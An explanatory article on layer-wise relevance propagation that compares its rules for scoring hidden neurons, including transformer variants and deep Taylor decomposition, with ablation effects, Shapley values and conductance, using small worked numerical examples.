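# Neuron relevance from layer-wise relevance propagation as a measure of a neuron's importance

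## What a neuron's relevance is and how it is computed

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the score that the network gave to its answer and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until every part of the input has a share. Sebastian Bach and colleagues published the method in 2015, mainly for image classifiers, and later work extended it to recurrent networks and to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Most users look only at the resulting heatmap over pixels or words, but the method also gives every hidden neuron a share of the score. This share is the neuron's relevance, and people often read it as the neuron's importance for the prediction.

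### Activations, weights and the output score

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. On a given input each neuron takes one numerical value, its activation. The network computes it from the layer below: it multiplies each lower activation by a weight (a number that training has settled), adds up the products and a constant, the bias, and puts the sum through a non-linear function $g$:

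$$a_k = g(z_k), \qquad z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$$

Here $j$ indexes the lower neurons and $k$ is the neuron above them. In image classifiers $g$ is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The product $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is neuron $j$'s contribution to neuron $k$ on this input, and most of LRP concerns how to treat these products.

The last layer holds one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, such as each object class or each possible next word. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, but LRP normally starts from the logit of the answer being studied.

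Attribution means determining how much each part of the input or network contributed to that score. In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, uses this case to set out three requirements for explanations in general. The contributions should add up to the output, apart from the bias. They should depend on the input as well as the weights, which rules out using $w_i$ alone because it is the same for every input. Their signs should show whether a feature counts for or against the decision, so if a classifier separates city scenes from everything else, buildings should score above zero and trees below. A deep network as a whole is far from linear, so LRP applies the linear method to one neuron at a time.

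### The backward pass

LRP first runs the network forwards and stores all activations. It then sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron equal to its logit and works downwards from there. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, describe each step as an exchange of messages. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ sends to every neuron $j$ that feeds it the message

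$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = v_{jk} R_k, \qquad \sum_j v_{jk} = 1,$$

and the relevance of neuron $j$ is the sum of all the messages that reach it from above:

$$R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

The fractions $v_{jk}$ add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and equals the logit. This property, called conservation, holds only approximately when biases take a share of the relevance, and many different ways of dividing the relevance satisfy it.

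LRP computes the relevance of a pixel from the relevance of neurons in the first hidden layer, which it computes from the second, and so on up the network. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), who adapt LRP to transformers in *AttnLRP*, say that the relevance of each hidden neuron therefore comes "as a by-product", and they propose ranking neurons by it to find the most influential ones. This takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. Methods that perturb units and measure the effect on the output need new runs for each layer they score, which takes a great deal of computation in a large model.

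A hidden neuron's relevance depends on the division rules in the layers above it, not on those in the layers below. For example, Samek and colleagues list special rules for the pixel layer, which change the heatmap but not any hidden neuron's score. Because a heatmap reflects the rules of all layers together, a good result for the heatmap is only indirect evidence about the hidden neurons' scores.

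### Four rules for dividing relevance

The versions of LRP differ in the fraction $v_{jk}$. The basic rule (LRP-0 in the literature) divides in proportion to each signed contribution:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k$$

The bias sits in the denominator, as if it were one more neuron with activation 1, and keeps its portion. The trouble comes when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Then $z_k$ is close to zero and the fractions become huge. The ε-rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to push the denominator away from zero:

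$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

Some relevance vanishes into the added term, most of it at neurons whose inputs are weak or contradict each other.

The α1β0-rule, also known as the z+ rule, throws away all negative contributions and divides among the positive ones. With $(\cdot)^+$ for "the number if positive, otherwise zero":

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_l z_{lk}^+}\, R_k$$

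Its odd name comes from a family of rules that pass on $\alpha$ times the relevance through the positive contributions and $-\beta$ times through the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. A positive bias counts among the positive contributions here. The γ-rule is a compromise, which gives positive weights extra pull and keeps the negative ones:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l\,(w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)}\, R_k$$

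At $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches α1β0. This form assumes that the incoming activations are positive, as they are after a ReLU, and so does α1β0 as it is usually applied. Achtibat and colleagues use a more general form that adjusts the contributions instead of the weights and strengthens the negative ones where $z_k$ is negative.

A tiny network makes the difference concrete. Three hidden neurons have activations 3, 1 and 1, their weights to the output are 2, −1 and 1, and there is no bias. The contributions are 6, −1 and 1, so the output is 6. The second neuron lowers the output. These are the relevances under each rule, with a deliberately large $\varepsilon$ to make its effect visible, and with one more member of the α-β family for comparison:

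| Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| ε-rule, ε = 2 | 4.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 5.54 | −0.46 | 0.92 | 6 |
| α1β0 | 5.14 | 0 | 0.86 | 6 |
| α2β1 | 10.29 | −6 | 1.71 | 6 |

The basic rule and α1β0 both conserve the output exactly. Under the basic rule, each neuron's relevance equals its contribution. Under α1β0, the positive contributions add up to 7, so neuron 1 gets 6/7 of the output and neuron 3 gets 1/7. Neuron 2, which lowers the output, gets zero, the same score as a neuron that was switched off. Under α2β1, neuron 2 gets −6 because it is the only negative contributor and receives the whole negative portion. Four of these five divisions sum to 6, and their scores for neuron 2 range from −6 to 0.

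The choice of rule also affects relevance in lower layers. Suppose a neuron $p$ one layer below supplies a third of neuron 1's activation, all of neuron 2's, and none of neuron 3's. Under the basic rule, $p$ receives $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6 = 2$ from neuron 1 and −1 from neuron 2, so its relevance is 1. Under α1β0, it receives 1.71 from neuron 1 and nothing from neuron 2. Its relevance is therefore 71 percent higher under α1β0, which doesn't count its contribution to the inhibitory neuron.

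Samek and colleagues recommend different rules for different layers. They reserve the basic rule for simple functions, such as the very top layers, because it stays close to the function and its gradient, which is noisy in deep networks. They suggest the ε-rule for fully connected layers, and γ or α1β0 for the lower convolutional layers, where a unit (a filter) applies the same weights at every position of the image. Pooling layers that pass on the largest of several values send all relevance to the input with that value. Many of these rules can also be derived as local Taylor expansions, an approach known as deep Taylor decomposition.

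Samek and colleagues suggest α1β0 as the default rule for every hidden layer of a new ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to tune. Binder and colleagues tested rules on 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places by replacing pixels with random values, highest relevance first, and recording how fast the classifier's score fell. The ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ did best on both sets and α1β0 did worst. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that α1β0 tends to be too unselective for explaining image classifiers, but report that it did very well for pruning and for a network that answers questions about pictures. It seems that the right rule depends on the purpose, and that "the relevance of neuron 2" has a definite value only once the rule is specified.

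### Rules for transformers

A transformer processes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token. Attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, take turns adding to these vectors. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while MLPs process each token separately by applying a weight matrix, a non-linearity and a second weight matrix. In a transformer, a neuron is a unit just after this non-linearity, and it has one activation and one relevance per token.

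Achtibat and colleagues use the existing ε-rule for the linear parts of language models. They use the γ-rule only in transformers for images, where they saw much more noise. Where a block's output is added to the running vector, each of the two summands receives relevance in proportion to its value. The MLP's share then passes back through the second weight matrix to the neurons.

LRP applies the identity rule to the activation function. This function has one input and one output, so the input receives all of the output's relevance. A neuron therefore has the same relevance before and after its activation function.

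Normalisation is harder to handle. Transformers repeatedly divide the running vector by its own standard deviation (or a similar measure of size). Doubling the vector hardly changes the output, so a linear approximation at the actual input assigns almost no relevance to the input and nearly all of it to the constant term. In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed treating the divisor as a fixed number, which makes the step linear and lets relevance pass through. Achtibat and colleagues keep this solution and derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero. It is not clearly the best for every kind of normalisation. In older image networks, where a neuron's neighbours suppress it, Binder and colleagues compared passing relevance straight through with an expansion that also assigns some to the neighbours. The expansion gave better pixel rankings with the ε-rule at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ or 1.

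In an attention layer, the network compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens, a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Each term in this sum is an attention weight times a value, and both factors depend on the input. Applying the ε-rule to each factor as though the other were fixed credits both with the full product, so the total relevance doubles. There are two common ways to avoid this double counting.

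Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, so all relevance goes to the values. This is stable and conserves the total relevance, but it gives a neuron no relevance for changing which tokens a later layer attends to, which it does through queries and keys. A neuron in an early layer may affect the prediction mainly in this way.

AttnLRP gives each factor half. Achtibat and colleagues show that the equal split is also the Shapley value of a product, a fair-division formula from game theory, when "absent" means zero. The half that goes to the attention weights must then pass through the softmax. With softmax inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevances $R_j$, the rule is

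$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big).$$

AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance. For example, the softmax turns comparison scores of 2 and 0 into attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If relevance 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second, the first score gets $2 \times (1 - 0.88) \approx 0.24$, the second gets 0, and the other 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by noting that a softmax produces weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output belongs to no input, much as with a bias. Earlier variants forced conservation at this step, so they could assign relevance to an input whose value is zero, and the next step down divides by that value. On one question about the 1922 Everest expedition, such rules produced relevances of the order of $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and the frozen-attention variant stayed between −4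 and 4.

Products also occur in gated layers, where one unit, the gate, scales the signal from another. Such layers are found in the LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences, and in the feed-forward blocks of models such as Llama. Samek and colleagues describe three rules for dividing relevance between the gate and the signal. If the gate is 0.1, the signal is 2, and relevance 4 arrives at their product, the first rule gives all 4 to the signal. The second divides it in proportion to the activations, giving 3.81 to the signal and 0.19 to the gate. The third, which AttnLRP uses, gives 2 to each. Samek and colleagues report a clear advantage for the first rule on standard LSTMs. Its rationale is that a gate acts more like a weight than like a carrier of information. However, this rule gives every gate unit a score of zero by construction, so it can't be used to rank them.

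AttnLRP outperforms the variant with frozen attention on some models but not others. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested both on more than 28,000 sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. A good explanation should rank the verb's subject first, so they measured the mean of one over the subject's rank, where 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP scored 0.81 and the frozen variant 0.53. On GPT-2 small, AttnLRP scored 0.63 and the frozen variant 0.71. They could not explain why the model families differ. These scores are for input tokens. For neurons, the argument for AttnLRP is the one about queries and keys, which is based on how the rules are constructed.

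According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementations for transformers, by Ali's group and others, applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks, which contain the neurons. Arras and colleagues date the first implementation for a complete transformer to 2023, which matters when reading older results.

### Relevance as a modified gradient

All of this sounds like a lot of special code, and for years it was: toolboxes replaced the backward step of every layer. Arras and colleagues give proofs that one can get the same numbers from ordinary automatic differentiation. The starting point is the method known as gradient times input, which scores a unit by its activation multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. For a linear layer this already is the basic rule. If $R_k = z_k\,\partial f/\partial z_k$ in the layer above, the chain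 rule gives

$$a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k .$$

In the three-neuron example the derivatives are the output weights, 2, −1 and 1, and multiplying by the activations returns 6, −1 and 1.

The non-linear steps must be rewritten so that their values stay the same but their derivatives change. For an activation function, one replaces $g(z)$ by $z \cdot [g(z)/z]$ and freezes the bracket, meaning that it is treated as a constant during differentiation. The derivative is then the ratio $g(z)/z$ instead of the true slope. For a ReLU the two are equal, so in a ReLU network without other non-linear parts the basic rule is gradient times input. For the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models, they differ: at $z = 1$ the ratio is 0.84 and the slope 1.08. One also freezes the divisor in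 normalisation and, in the variant that holds them constant, the attention weights. For AttnLRP's equal split, one freezes half of the product. AttnLRP's softmax rule is already gradient times input and needs no change. The α1β0 rule can be implemented in the same way, with a frozen ratio between the full sum and its positive part.

The practical gain is simpler code, which also ran 1.5 to 2 times faster than the original AttnLRP toolbox in their timings, and a division that needs no $\varepsilon$ because no fraction appears. There is a conceptual gain as well. Relevance always has the form

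$$R_j = a_j \cdot c_j,$$

an activation times a coefficient, where $c_j$ is a gradient that LRP has altered at chosen places. It follows that a neuron with activation zero has relevance zero, whatever would have happened had it been active.

### Positional information

A transformer has no built-in representation of word order, so designers supply one, either by adding a position vector to each token's vector at the input or by rotating the queries and keys in every attention layer by an angle that depends on position (rotary encoding, used in Llama). In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that all earlier LRP rules for transformers, including AttnLRP, ignore position encoding. When position vectors are added at the input, the relevance that reaches the input belongs partly to the token and partly to its position, so the scores no longer add up to the output if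 an explanation reports only the token's part. Their method treats the input as pairs of token and position, and adds rules that send relevance to the position vectors or, for rotary encoding, to each layer's rotation matrices.

On Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, they ranked tokens and measured how well the prediction held up under perturbation (higher is better). AttnLRP scored 0.779 and their method 0.796. A version using only positional relevance, which had previously been ignored, came surprisingly close at 0.771. But their method also changes how scores are combined, adding up only positive values, layer by layer. Without that step, its score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP, though it stayed ahead on a second measure, of error. So some of the improvement seems to come from the aggregation rather than the positions.

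The objection is weaker for hidden neurons. When positional encodings are added at the input, the omitted split happens below the first hidden layer, so it cannot change any neuron's relevance. With rotary encoding it could, because relevance assigned to a rotation matrix in a high layer may be missing from lower layers. The experiments of Bakish and colleagues cover tokens and image patches but do not measure the size of this effect on neurons.

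### From relevance to an importance score

For a single input, LRP assigns each neuron one signed number at each position. A statement like "this neuron matters for recognising cats" requires a single number per neuron. Reducing LRP's output to that one number involves several decisions, which can matter as much as the choice of propagation rule.

Ranking neurons by signed relevance puts those that support the answer at the top and those that oppose it at the bottom, while ranking by absolute value puts both at the top. In the example, neurons 2 and 3 tie by absolute value under the basic rule, although one lowers the output by 1 and the other raises it by 1. In an ordinary ReLU network, α1β0 assigns no negative relevance when the logit is positive, so the two rankings are the same.

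A convolutional filter has a relevance at every position in the image, and a transformer neuron has one at every token, so these values must be combined to give one score per neuron. Summing is the natural choice because relevances are shares of one total, and their sum is also a share of it. However, opposite signs cancel. A filter with +3 on the animal and −3 on the background sums to zero, while its absolute values sum to 6. For heatmaps, Samek and colleagues sum over a pixel's channels and then take the absolute value. Taking absolute values before summing can give different numbers, for neurons as well as for pixels.

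A neuron's score for a task is its average relevance over a set of inputs, called the reference samples. (Achtibat and colleagues instead use this term for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and so give a hint of what it responds to.) The average depends on which inputs are in the set and on the sign of the relevance for each one. A neuron with relevance +2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half has a mean of zero.

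A neuron's relevance also depends on the value at which the backward pass starts. All the rules above are proportional to the starting relevance, so starting from 1 instead of from the logit divides every score for that input by the logit. Within one input, this preserves the order of the neurons if the logit is positive and flips every sign if it is negative. Averaging over inputs can change the order even when all logits are positive. For example, if two reference samples have logits 20 and 2, neuron A might hold 10 percent of the relevance in the first and 60 percent in the second, and neuron B 20 percent and 10 percent. Starting from the logit, A averages 1.6 and B 2.1. Starting from 1, A averages 0.35 and B 0.15. Starting from the logit favours neurons that are active on the inputs with the largest logits, while starting from 1 counts every input equally. The two are easy to confuse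 in code, because with the modified gradient a starting gradient of 1 corresponds to a starting relevance equal to the logit.

Propagation can also start from the difference between two logits. Arras and colleagues use the logits of the singular and the plural verb, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. A neuron that makes any verb more likely can have a large relevance for the logit of "is" and almost none for the difference between the logits of "is" and "are".

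## What relevance means mathematically, compared with the effect of removing a neuron

The argument for treating relevance as importance is roughly as follows. LRP propagates the output score backward through the network without adding to it, so each neuron's relevance is its share of the output. These shares have a mathematical basis, because the theory of deep Taylor decomposition derives the propagation rules by applying ordinary calculus to one neuron at a time. A neuron with a large share must therefore have been important in producing the output.

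Experimenters usually mean something else by importance. They switch a neuron off, let the layers above it recompute, and see how much the output changes. Let $f(a)$ be the output score as a function of the activations in one hidden layer, and let $a_{\setminus j}$ be the same activations with neuron $j$ set to zero. The neuron's ablation effect is then

$$\Delta_j = f(a) - f(a_{\setminus j}).$$

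The three-neuron network in the previous section has activations 3, 1 and 1 and output weights 2, −1 and 1, so its ablation effects are 6, −1 and 1. The basic rule gives exactly these numbers, but α1β0 does not. Both rules conserve the output, so conservation can't explain why the basic rule agrees with ablation here.

### Conservation allows almost any division

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) calls an explanation conservative if its scores add up to the output, and consistent if it is conservative and no score is negative. The paper gives two examples of consistent but useless explanations. One spreads the output evenly over all pixels of every image, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Scores for hidden neurons can be consistent and useless too. In the three-neuron network, the scores 2,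 2 and 2 add up to the output of 6, but so do 0, 6 and 0, which assign the whole output to the neuron that lowers it.

Montavon and colleagues conclude that one cannot list every property a meaningful explanation should have, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest. Achtibat and colleagues treat every conservative division of the output as a possible solution, but require a faithful one to also approximate the function it divides. How meaningful a neuron's share of the output is therefore depends on the rule used to compute it.

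Shapley values have a stronger mathematical foundation because they are the only formula that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. Neurons are switched on one at a time, and a neuron's Shapley value is the change in the output when it is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of an explanation or of the axioms it should satisfy.

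### Deep Taylor decomposition

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one around a reference point $\tilde a$:

$$f(a) \approx f(\tilde a) + \sum_j (a_j - \tilde a_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{\tilde a}$$

If the reference is a root, meaning that $f(\tilde a) = 0$, the terms of the sum divide the output among the inputs. Each term is the difference between an input and its reference value, multiplied by the slope of the function with respect to that input. For a picture of a building, Montavon and colleagues imagine the reference as the same picture with the building blurred away.

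This works badly for a deep network taken as a whole. The search for a nearby root is slow and may fail, a tiny and meaningless change to the image can be enough to remove the score, and the gradient is noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It assumes that the relevance of an upper neuron is its activation times a constant:

$$R_k \approx c_k \cdot \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

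As long as neuron $k$ is active, this function is linear in the lower activations, so the expansion has no error. Neuron $k$ then sends neuron $j$ the message $(a_j - \tilde a_j)\,w_{jk}\,c_k$, and the rules differ only in their reference points. These are the references for the three-neuron network, where the constant at the output is 1:

| Rule | Reference activations | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
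| Basic | 0, 0, 0 | 6, −1, 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.5, −0.75, 0.75 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 0.23, 0.54, 0.08 | 5.54, −0.46, 0.92 |
| α1β0 | 0.43, 1, 0.14 | 5.14, 0, 0.86 |
| w² | 1, 2, 0 | 4, 1, 1 |

The reference for α1β0 multiplies the activations of the two supporting neurons, 1 and 3, by the same factor $s$ and leaves the opposing neuron 2 unchanged. The output is then $7s - 1$, which reaches zero at $s = 1/7$. Neuron 1's activation falls from 3 to 3/7, and multiplying this change by its weight of 2 gives a relevance of 5.14. Neuron 2's activation does not change, so its relevance is zero. The reference for the ε-rule scales all three activations down to a fraction $\varepsilon/(z+\varepsilon) = 2/8$ of their values. The output there is still 1.5, which is the amount of relevance that the rule loses.

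The w² rule, which Montavon and colleagues derive for inputs that can take any value, uses the nearest root by Euclidean distance. Moving to that root raises neuron 2 from 1 to 2. Because neuron 2 is inhibitory, raising it lowers the output, and the rule gives it a relevance of +1. The scores are conservative and none is negative, but the inhibitory neuron receives the same score as neuron 3.

Ablation instead compares the network with a separate reference for each neuron, in which only that neuron is zero. In a deep Taylor decomposition, several neurons usually change at once, and the rule divides the joint change among them.

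The two assumptions are that $c_k$ is constant and that the reference point is legitimate. Samek and colleagues argue for the first by induction. The constant is 1 at the output. In lower layers, the coefficient depends on the activations only through two nested sums, so any one activation has little influence on it. Montavon and colleagues also treat the coefficient as approximately constant. Sixt and Landgraf reply that no constant can hold for all inputs, and that a constant that holds locally requires the reference point to stay where the network's gradient is the same.

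A small calculation supports the induction argument for wide layers but also shows its limits. Suppose 100 neurons, each with activation 1 and weight 1, feed a ReLU with bias −50. The output is 50, and α1β0 gives each neuron a relevance of 0.5. Since each activation is 1, each coefficient is also 0.5. If one neuron is removed, the coefficients of the others barely change, falling to 49/99, or about 0.495. But removing a neuron lowers the output by 1, twice its relevance, so a nearly constant coefficient can still be wrong for predicting the effect of ablation.

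A ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space and changes slope at their borders, so a first-order Taylor expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. Montavon and colleagues require biases of zero or less so that the network's output is zero at the origin, which can then serve as the reference point. Sixt and Landgraf note that this is not enough, because with negative biases every ReLU may be off at the origin, in which case the gradient is zero and the origin lies in a different region from any input with a positive score.

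They also tested this on a small network with three layers of ten units, comparing the gradient at each of 1,000 random inputs with the gradient at the reference points of four rules. Every rule produced some references in the wrong region, and some references gave the same output as the original input, so moving to them explained nothing. This is enough to refute a general guarantee, but the network had random, untrained weights, so the test doesn't measure the error in a trained model.

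Their two theorems matter more for the meaning of relevance. If the reference points do not change with small changes in the layer's activations, the recursive expansion reduces to the network's ordinary gradient times the distance from the reference. Deep Taylor decomposition is then no more stable than the gradient, although it was designed to be. If the reference points do move with the activations, the relevance of the layers below depends on how fast they move, and the theory does not restrict this rate. One could then justify any explanation by choosing suitable reference points.

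This does not make the rules arbitrary, because α1β0 gives one definite answer for each network and input. But deriving a rule from a Taylor expansion does not show that the rule is correct. Samek and colleagues regard the freedom to choose reference points as a strength, because it lets designers fit a rule to each type of layer. A Taylor derivation is useful for seeing what a rule compares the network with, but it leaves the choice of comparison to the user, and in the α-β family only α1β0 has such a derivation.

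### When relevance equals the ablation effect

Like relevance, the ablation effect is the neuron's activation times a coefficient:

$$\Delta_j = a_j \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\big(a_1, \dots, t\,a_j, \dots, a_n\big)\, dt$$

The integral is the average slope of the output as neuron $j$ goes from zero to its actual activation while the other neurons in its layer keep their actual activations. In a ReLU network, the basic rule instead gives gradient times activation, so it uses the slope at the neuron's actual activation.

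*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves this equality for piecewise linear activation functions, provided the biases stay in the denominators and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) state it for the ε-rule in general, although it is exact only in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

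The basic rule therefore gives the exact ablation effect whenever the output is linear in the neuron over the whole path. This is always true in the last hidden layer, because a logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. In lower layers it is true if switching the neuron off pushes no ReLU above it across its threshold. For example, removing the neuron $p$ from the previous section lowers neuron 1's activation from 3 to 2 and neuron 2's from 1 to 0, so the output falls by 1, from 6 to 5. The basic rule also gave 1, while α1β0 gave 1.71.

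When ReLUs do switch, relevance overstates the ablation effect if the slope grows as the neuron becomes more active, because the slope at the neuron's actual activation is then steeper than the average. If the output levels off, relevance understates the effect. In a deep network, the slope can both rise and fall along the path from the neuron's activation down to zero. Sixt and Landgraf recall that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, so this path may cross many of them. The slope at the neuron's actual activation is then a poor guide to the total change.

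In transformers with smooth activation functions, there is some reason to expect LRP to track ablation better than gradient times activation does, but no guarantee. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* interprets LRP's ratio $g(z)/z$ as the average slope of the non-linearity between 0 and $z$, provided that $g(0) = 0$. Multiplying this slope by $z$ gives the exact ablation effect if a single neuron supplies all of $z$. For example, if one neuron with activation 1 and weight 1 feeds a GELU, its ablation effect and LRP relevance are both 0.84, while gradient times activation gives 1.08. If two such neurons feed the same GELU, LRP loses this advantage. Removing one lowers the output by 1.11, while LRP gives each neuron 0.98 and gradient times activation gives 1.09.

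So far, ablation has meant setting a neuron's activation to zero. Many experimenters instead set it to its average over a dataset, because zero may be an unusual value for that neuron. If neuron 1 in the three-neuron network has activation 3 on every input, replacing its activation with the mean changes nothing, although its relevance under the basic rule is 6 out of 6. The first-order estimate for this kind of ablation is $(a_j - \bar a_j)\,\partial f/\partial a_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the mean activation. LRP's usual rules do not compute this estimate.

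### Two neurons, both needed or either sufficient

Shares and ablation effects disagree most clearly when neurons depend on each other. For example, two neurons with activations $u_1 = u_2 = 1$ could feed into either of two small networks.

In the first network both neurons are needed:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$$

The output is 1. Removing either neuron reduces the sum inside the ReLU to 0, so each has an ablation effect of 1. The basic rule divides a relevance of 1 in proportion to the contributions, which are 1 from each neuron and −1 from the bias. These sum to 1, so each neuron gets $1/1 \cdot 1 = 1$ and the bias gets −1. The α1β0-rule ignores the negative bias and divides the relevance in proportion to the two positive contributions, so each neuron gets 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.5 each, because the first neuron added changes the output by 0, the second changes it by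 1, and each neuron's value is its average over the two orders.

In the second network either neuron is enough:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1)$$

The two ReLUs have values 2 and 1, so the output is again 1. Removing either neuron changes these values to 1 and 0, which leaves the output at 1. Each neuron's ablation effect is therefore 0, although removing both reduces the output to 0.

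Under the basic rule, the upper ReLUs receive relevances of 2 and −1. The first passes 1 to each neuron. The second has contributions of 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1, so it passes −1 to each neuron and +1 to its bias. Each neuron ends up with $1 - 1 = 0$, and the bias receives the entire output. Under α1β0, the second ReLU receives nothing because it enters with a minus sign, and the first receives 1 and passes 0.5 to each neuron. The Shapley values are also 0.5, because whichever neuron is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0.

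So the basic rule agrees with ablation in both networks, and α1β0 agrees with Shapley. The second agreement occurs only because the two neurons are interchangeable, so any method that treats them alike and assigns no relevance to the bias must give each of them half the output. The agreement disappears if $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 1$ in the first network, which makes the output 2. Neuron 1 alone produces 1 and neuron 2 alone produces 0, so neuron 1 contributes either 1 or 2 and neuron 2 contributes either 0 or 1, depending on which is added first. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.5 and 0.5, while α1β0 divides the output in the ratio 2 to 1 and gives 1.33 and 0.67. The two methods also disagree in the original three-neuron network. Its output is linear, so the Shapley values are 6, −1 and 1, and α1β0 matches none of them.

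*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) compares methods by how they allocate interactions, the effects that arise only from several inputs together. For two neurons, one can measure the interaction as the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. This gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in the first network and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ in the second. Each neuron's ablation effect is its effect alone plus the whole interaction, which is $0 + 1 = 1$ in the first network and $1 - 1 = 0$ in the second. Its Shapley value includes only half the interaction.

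Because ablation counts the interaction twice, ablation effects don't in general add up to the output. Here they add up to 2 and 0, while the output is 1 in both cases. Relevance scores for the two neurons therefore can't equal these effects and also sum to the output, as conservation requires. Wherever neurons interact, conservation is incompatible with reading relevance as the effect of ablation, unless something else can make up the difference.

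### What the biases absorb

Under the basic rule the biases absorb it. For the activations in any layer of a ReLU network,

$$f = \sum_j a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k},$$

where $k$ runs over all neurons above that layer, including the output. The first sum is the relevance of the layer's neurons and the second is what the biases hold. In the network where both neurons are needed, the two sums are 2 and −1. Where either suffices, they are 0 and 1. "This neuron has a 100 percent share of the output" is then true of both neurons in the first case, which is hardly what people expect of a share.

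Achtibat and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. One is to distribute the bias's relevance equally over the neurons that feed the same unit, and the other is to leave the bias out of the division. In the first network, equal distribution gives each neuron $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and leaving out the bias gives $1/2 = 0.5$. In the second, both methods change the messages of −1 to −0.5, so each neuron again gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The scores now add up, but they no longer distinguish two neurons that are both necessary from two that are interchangeable, because that difference is in the threshold, which the network stores in its bias.

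In their experiments on handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues kept biases at or below zero throughout training, in line with the theory. They also analyzed large networks that others had trained without this restriction, and there they treated each positive bias as an additional neuron that could receive relevance. A neuron's score therefore depends partly on how the implementation handles biases, which papers do not always report with their rankings.

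### Other definitions of neuron importance

Ablation is not the only alternative to relevance. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance, the flow of attribution through a hidden unit. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input and adds up the gradient's effect on the way. The hidden activations $a(t)$ change along with it, and the conductance of neuron $j$ is

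$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\big(a(t)\big)\,\frac{d a_j}{d t}\,dt.$$

*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), which applies the method to a search-ranking model, explains this intuitively. A neuron matters for the decision if it changes while the output depends on it, so its reaction along a stretch of the path where the output stays the same doesn't count.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance with ablation studies and a feature selection task, on an image classifier and a network that predicts the sentiment of reviews. Their implementation needed special gradient operators and did not scale well. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that total conductance equals integrated gradients along the path of the hidden layer, as in the formula above. They computed it with standard gradients.

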